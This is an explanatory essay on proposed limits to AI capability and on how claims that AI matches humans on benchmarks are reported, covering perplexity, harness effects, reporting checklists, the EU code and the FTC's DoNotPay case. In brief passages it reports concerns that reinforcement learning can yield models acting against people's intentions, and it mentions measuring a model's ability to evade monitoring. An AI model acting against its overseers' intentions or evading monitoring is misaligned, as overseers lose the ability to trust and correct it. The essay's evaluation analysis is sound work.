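On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal specifies no first limit, no one to check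 compliance and no penalty.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

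Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors. Perplexity has no maximum score, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

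According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike an IQ score, perplexity isn't scaled against a reference group of people. It is an odd measure to use for limiting how far AI may exceed humans, because it measures next-token prediction, which people are poor at. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small language models of the time were better at it than people.

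Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's figures too, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises these drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, which is not an IQ scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. His third is that a limit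 on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. In that time OpenAI's models went from failing easy programming puzzles they had not seen before to producing work that graders often rated as highly as a professional's. The blog also notes that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

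Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best ones (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not be, especially if companies put all their effort into unrestricted methods. The estimate is an argument against relying on perplexity alone, but halving the speed would still be a large effect.

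Perplexity understates the risk in a safety decision because it leaves out everything that later training, tools and repeated attempts can add to a model's abilities. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual risks but harder to standardise. Changing only the harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 35 points, so companies that agreed on a limit to overall capability would also have to agree on how much effort to put into getting the best performance from each model before recording its score.

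## What should a report of a human-level result contain, and who can require it?

A report of a human-level result should identify the people who took the test, give the sample size and margin of error, describe the test conditions for both the people and the AI, state what the test leaves out, and record any later change to the figures. Published checklists already contain most of these rules, but companies follow them unevenly and nobody can enforce them for every claim. Benchmark owners control only their own rankings, European regulators deal mainly with severe risks, and consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to bar a company from advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equal to a lawyer.

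### The existing checklists

The checklist by Wei, Paskov and colleagues covers only comparisons between people and AI, from the design of the human baseline to its publication. According to the checklist, researchers should decide which population to study, recruit enough people from it, give them tasks equivalent to the model's, motivate them to do well and publish the details.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew on that work in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 28-criterion standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A company that uses a human baseline must at least state how many people took part, their qualifications and results, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full marks, it must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, give a margin of error and disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI test. A company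 without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. The company's own report must include all of this, even if the benchmark's original paper already does.

Medicine has similar guidelines. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to a long-standing checklist for randomised trials, and STARD-AI, from 2025, adapts a separate checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI report which version of a system they used, what expertise its users needed and what errors it made. STARD-AI is more relevant to typical human-level claims because it covers studies in which a system reads a scan or identifies a disease. Researchers who follow it also describe the patients, so readers can see whether the test included healthy people.

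In January 2026, the American standards institute, NIST, published draft voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is mainly for technical staff but should also help people who buy AI systems. The draft advises testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

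In July NIST followed this with another voluntary draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation of those less mature. This is a significant gap for human-level claims because a harness is part of the system, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which harness it used.

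### Six rules and the failures they would have prevented

If OpenAI had named its comparison group in 2023, it would have had to write that GPT-4 outscored 90 per cent of February bar exam candidates in Illinois, and readers could have asked why the comparison used February candidates. Naming the comparison group would also have exposed the June 2026 headline "Humans outperform AI" as unfounded, because no human had taken the mathematics test it referred to.

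A report also needs the sample size and a margin of error for both sides. Alibaba's lead over people on the SQuAD reading test, for example, was much smaller than the margin. McCaslin and colleagues give invented examples in which experts average 62 per cent, plus or minus 10.3 points, and a model averages 47.3, plus or minus 5.2. If the two results are independent, the margin for the difference is

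√(10.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 11.5

The experts' lead of 14.7 points is therefore probably real, although the two ranges overlap slightly. A reader needs both margins to work this out.

The number of runs matters too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests that ran each task five times on 14 models. The researchers found that a model often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions, and that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They recommend against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. They also want claims to state whether a person will check the system's work, since 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough with a human check but too low without one.

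Labelling the harness and the effort setting would have prevented the confusion over Astra. McCaslin and colleagues require reports to describe the prompts, tools and surrounding software and, for full marks, the limits on time and tokens. Reuel and colleagues found that none of the published AI agent results they collected recorded the limits set during the test. A tight limit can make a model look much weaker than it is, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol.

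Models are hard to compare fairly because a prompt that suits one may not suit another. NAAIMES recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allows testers to vary the prompts if they want to find each model's best performance. Google could therefore reasonably use its own method for Gemini Ultra, but it should have announced the comparison in which GPT-4 used the same method.

A report should state what the test left out in the same paragraph as the score. Babylon Health's comparison with doctors included no children, pregnant patients or skin complaints, and Microsoft's diagnostic test included no healthy people. Stating each omission takes one sentence, and would have helped a hospital more than reporting the score to another decimal place.

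The least developed rule is to log every change to a published figure. NAAIMES recommends recording each adjustment to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results, but this doesn't cover later changes to a company's web page. OpenAI's revised figures for Astra's launch show why the page needs a log too. Each entry should give the date, the old number, the new number and the reason. OpenAI nearly did this when it added a footnote explaining that a turn limit had lowered one of Sol's scores.

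### How closely companies follow the rules

Three of STREAM's authors used it to grade company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The resulting paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, counts how many of the applicable criteria each report met at least partly for each test. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

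Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, so the companies could have learned from one another. None of the reports met the other seven, even partly. No company gave an example question, fully explained how it got the best performance from its model, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Three reports are too few to represent the industry, and the graders acknowledge that others might mark them differently. But the graders chose companies that were already among the most open, so the typical report was probably worse.

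Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could not see how capable the model was. When the graders added experts' published scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. This comparison was not quite like for like, because on the virology test the experts had to select every correct statement, while the model had to pick only one answer. The graders disclosed this difference, as their own standard requires.

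The answer format also hid an improvement in OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the easier version of the virology test. On the harder version, o3 later scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that this format could make models of different ability look equal.

Outsiders seem to document their tests slightly better than developers do. Reuel and colleagues could compare developers' results with outsiders' for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' included 16.6 per cent of them on average.

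### One claim at three lengths

OpenAI's launch post for Astra quoted ARC Prize's president describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That was defensible, but it left out the harness and did not explain which humans he meant. A headline has room for the most important condition:

> With saved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than typical players in puzzle games

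The condition takes three words. A two-sentence summary can add the comparison group and both scores:

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels when the software running it kept its reasoning between moves. Its best score with that software was 99.9 per cent. But with ARC Prize's standard software it scored 62.7 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model.

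The full entry belongs in the system card or on a linked page, where buyers and risk assessors can find it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, at max effort with the Provider Adapter |
| People | About 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill |
| Human baseline | Median number of actions among players who completed the level |
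| Scores with reasoning kept | 98.6% at max effort, 99.9% at high effort |
| Scores with the standard harness | 62.7% at max effort, 54.8% at high effort |
| Like-for-like comparison | Astra 62.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, both with the standard harness |
| Runs and margin | One run per setting, no margin of error |
| Differences in conditions | People had a time limit; the model could store far more detail |
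| Cost of the best run | $18,817 |
| Contamination | Questions kept secret, but practice on similar games is possible |
| Not tested | Open-ended problems without fixed rules or a definite ending |
| Changes | OpenAI's draft gave 98.6%; the published post gave 99.9% |

ARC Prize had published most of this information, so nobody would have needed to run another test to write the entry. At 63 words, the summary is short enough to open a news story.

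### Benchmark owners, journals and newsrooms

A benchmark's owner has the most direct power over how results appear, at least on its own website. ARC Prize now lists scores from both harnesses and labels each one, but the labels did not stop OpenAI from publishing an uneven comparison in its own table. ARC Prize also has some influence over companies, because they need its cooperation to get a score on the secret games. In return, it could require them to publish both results or to name the harness next to the number.

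LMArena changed its rules to make results fairer and more reproducible after Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in 2025. The site said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Companies can also test several versions privately and publish only the best, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have done this. The winner may owe its place partly to luck, as with the five chatbots at Reading, so a ranking should state how many versions the company entered.

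Governments can run tests too. NIST has started a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen, beginning with models that read both pictures and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This reduces contamination and means that the same body tests every model. The programme will provide a suitable human baseline only if NIST also tests people.

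Journals can refuse a paper without a completed checklist, and many medical journals require trial reports to follow the CONSORT guideline. Many machine learning conferences have adopted reproducibility checklists since 2019. But an AI company can announce a model without going through a journal or conference, so these requirements cover few of the claims that attract the most attention.

Newsrooms can act faster. An editor could refuse to print "better than humans" until the reporter has found out who the humans were and whether they were tested under the same conditions as the AI. If the company won't say, the reporter can include that in the story. Trials with press offices offer little evidence that such qualifications reduce coverage. A newsroom can also correct an article at its original address, so that people who follow an old link see the change.

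### The European code of practice

The European Union can require more than any of these bodies, but only for certain tests. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and they can show they meet those duties by following a code of practice published in 2025. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code requires tests to have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same result).

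Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law behind it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that told the Commission its model was worse than virologists at planning an experiment would need good evidence.

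However, the code's safety chapter covers severe risks, so it would not normally apply to a claim that a model reads better than people. Developers send their full reports to the regulator, but the public may see only a summary. The code could therefore improve the evidence for safety decisions without making headlines more accurate.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told consumers that it could produce "perfectly valid legal documents" and let them sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, calling what the robot did "astonishingly similar" to the work of human lawyers. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the quotation came from an opinion piece by a high-school student on a blog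 that the newspaper hosted for young people.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, charged in September 2024 that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its documents and advice. The FTC also alleged that some advertised features did not exist. DoNotPay agreed to settle. According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company did not admit liability and said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of services it had long since discontinued. It had separately agreed to settle a lawsuit by a customer who said some of his documents were too badly drafted to use.

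In January 2025, the FTC's commissioners voted 5-0 to approve a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay may no longer tell customers that its chatbot is as good as a human lawyer unless it can back the claim with adequate evidence. According to the FTC's case summary, the restriction covers claims to substitute for any professional service.

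Unlike GPT-4's bar exam or Astra's puzzle games, DoNotPay had no score to misinterpret. The FTC alleged that the company had made claims it could not substantiate, as the agency's letter to a commenter explains (FTC, 2025), so it did not have to prove that the chatbot was worse than a lawyer. That puts the burden of testing on the advertiser, who can do it more easily than customers can. A bar exam score alone would probably not have been enough to substantiate DoNotPay's claims.

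Consumer law also has limits. The order came years after the first affected customers had subscribed, and $193,000 would be a negligible sum for a large AI company. Ferguson supported the complaint but stressed that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit from action against a company that built an accurate legal system or honestly advertised a weaker one. The case gives companies a reason to test claims about professional work before they advertise them. It is less clear what the FTC would do about a real benchmark score with a missing footnote, especially if few customers relied on it.

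### Cost, secrecy and careless answers

Companies may object that this reporting is expensive. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, though it can also save time later when colleagues need the same information. Recruiting specialists adds to the cost. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example of a good human baseline, 15 experts each earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $359,000 in total.

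Reporting that each setting was run only once, however, takes no extra work. The rules mostly require companies to disclose what they did. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

A better objection is that a detailed report on a test about biological weapons could help somebody build one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let companies leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them publicly. Companies can also black out parts of an example question. Readers then have to trust the independent body, and a company could label a detail dangerous when it is only embarrassing. But the objection rarely applies to the human baseline, because knowing how many experts took the test and how many hours they had would not help anyone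 make a weapon.

A company can also fill in a checklist carelessly. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. They warn that a report can meet the whole standard even if the test is badly flawed, because the standard covers only the reporting. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes repeating a result from repeating the conclusion drawn from it. Another team could reproduce Astra's lower score every time and still be wrong to conclude that the model cannot solve the games.

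Reuel and colleagues point out that forms people must fill in by hand have seen little use. Their alternative automatically collects details from public sources and tells readers what is missing, with notes such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It gives no grades, so companies have less reason to tailor their reports to get a good one, but it can only collect what has been published.

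### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He argues that a benchmark's ranking of models is more dependable than their scores. His best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original method to build a new version in 2019, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed because the new photographs were harder for all of them.

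If Hardt is right, much of the detail in these checklists matters less to someone who only wants the best model. A buyer can use a ranking even if every score is ten points too high. The models still have to be tested under the same conditions, because the method can change the ranking. Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU with one method and lost to it with another.

A ranking of models may hold up on new questions even when a human-level claim does not, because people and models respond to them differently. In the re-test of SQuAD, the best model matched practised readers on the original questions but scored about ten points below them on questions about Amazon reviews.

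A ranking also cannot show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. The best of ten models may be unable to attack a well-protected computer, or all ten may be able to.
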